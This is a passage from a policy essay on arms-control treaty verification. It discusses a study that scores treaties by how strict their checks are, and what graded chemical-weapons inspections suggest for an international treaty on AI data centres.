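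The exceptions are large. The Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.82, although it covers some of the most dangerous weapons. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory, scores 36.47, above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues attribute such cases to the political conditions of the negotiations. Washington and Moscow accepted strict checks because each had the same incentive and ability to demand them of the other. Treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks, even on equally dangerous weapons.

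Symmetry doesn't explain every high score. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranks fourth, at 48.82, but its inspections applied only to Iran, not to the six powers on the other side. Iran accepted them in return for relief from sanctions. Pressure can evidently produce strict checks too, although it is hard to imagine anyone putting that much pressure on the United States or China over AI.

The 14-point gap also depends heavily on a few treaties. Three of the four highest-scoring agreements are between Washington and Moscow: START I, New START and the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles. If 16 of the 31 agreements are high-risk and average 35 points, leaving out those three would lower the average to 30 and shrink the gap to 9 points. Much of the apparent effect of danger may therefore come from the unusual relationship between Washington and Moscow.

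The choice of weights can also change which treaty ranks higher. For example, two treaties might differ only in their marks for mechanism count and automatic triggers, with the first getting 0.8 and 0.2 and the second 0.4 and 0.7. The first scores higher with weights of 2.0 and 1.5 (1.90 to 1.85), but the second scores higher with equal weights (1.1 to 1.0). The team knew its weights were a judgement and built an online tool that lets users change them. This is a fair way to handle the problem, but it doesn't settle which ranking is right.

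Some of the study's scores are also open to dispute. The Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35, even though it opens every station to members' observers at any time. A single score per treaty would also describe the Chemical Weapons Convention poorly, because a Schedule 1 laboratory and a paint factory face very different checks. The study is reasonable evidence that danger and verification are loosely correlated across treaties. It can't show that grading within a treaty makes states more willing to sign, which is the question for AI.

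Wan and colleagues base their advice on AI on what seems politically possible. They think that reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events could carry over to the most advanced models, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to introduce and justify. However, they also find that governance in proportion to risk works best when it prioritises depth of access and triggers, so AI inspection without deep access would lack one of the two features they consider most important.

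### Whether grading helps or gives states a way out

The best argument for grading is that it gives fewer people a reason to object. In 1997, supporters of the Convention could answer the claim that it would burden 8,000 companies by pointing to a short form and about 200 sites open to inspection. They couldn't have given that answer for a treaty with one strict rule for every chemical plant, and the negotiators probably couldn't have finished such a treaty. Grading also lets governments start with rules they can accept. They can agree to declare their data centres now, learn how inspections work at a few of them, and then tighten the rules.

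Graded inspection makes strict checks easier to defend where they apply. An inspector with wide powers at 34 sites is less alarming than one with the same powers everywhere, and a company in the top tier can't easily claim the rules are a pretext for general snooping.

The opposing argument is that tiers let governments agree to many inspections of things they don't mind showing. The clearest evidence comes from the industry's 1991 proposal. Companies were ready to open every capable plant, but the United States cut the list to keep inspectors away from military sites, and later added the presidential veto. Neither change was made because the excluded sites posed a low risk of chemical weapons. Half of the OPCW's industry inspection effort now goes to the lightest tier, and nobody has used the procedure for suspicious sites.

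An AI treaty could repeat this on a larger scale. Inspectors might visit commercial data centres every few months and publish reassuring statistics while military clusters and secret government projects went uninspected. The treaty would still have some value, because commercial developers currently build many of the most capable models. But if governments moved their most dangerous work to exempt sites, inspectors would keep reporting few violations while covering less of that work each year.

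Graded inspection addresses companies' reluctance better than governments', and for AI, governments look harder to persuade. A different order of negotiation might help. The chemical negotiators left the conduct of challenge inspections until the last stage of the talks, when the pressure to finish was greatest. AI negotiators could instead begin with the top tier and settle whether it includes military sites before they discuss thresholds for anyone else.

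Starting there could also mean the talks never get any further. In an article on military AI, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) urges serious states to stop waiting for consensus and build a coalition before armed forces come to depend on these systems. The Convention needed only 65 ratifications to take effect, and many countries joined later. For AI, which countries join matters more than how many, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the largest data centres. A coalition of 65 countries without those two would have few of these centres to inspect.
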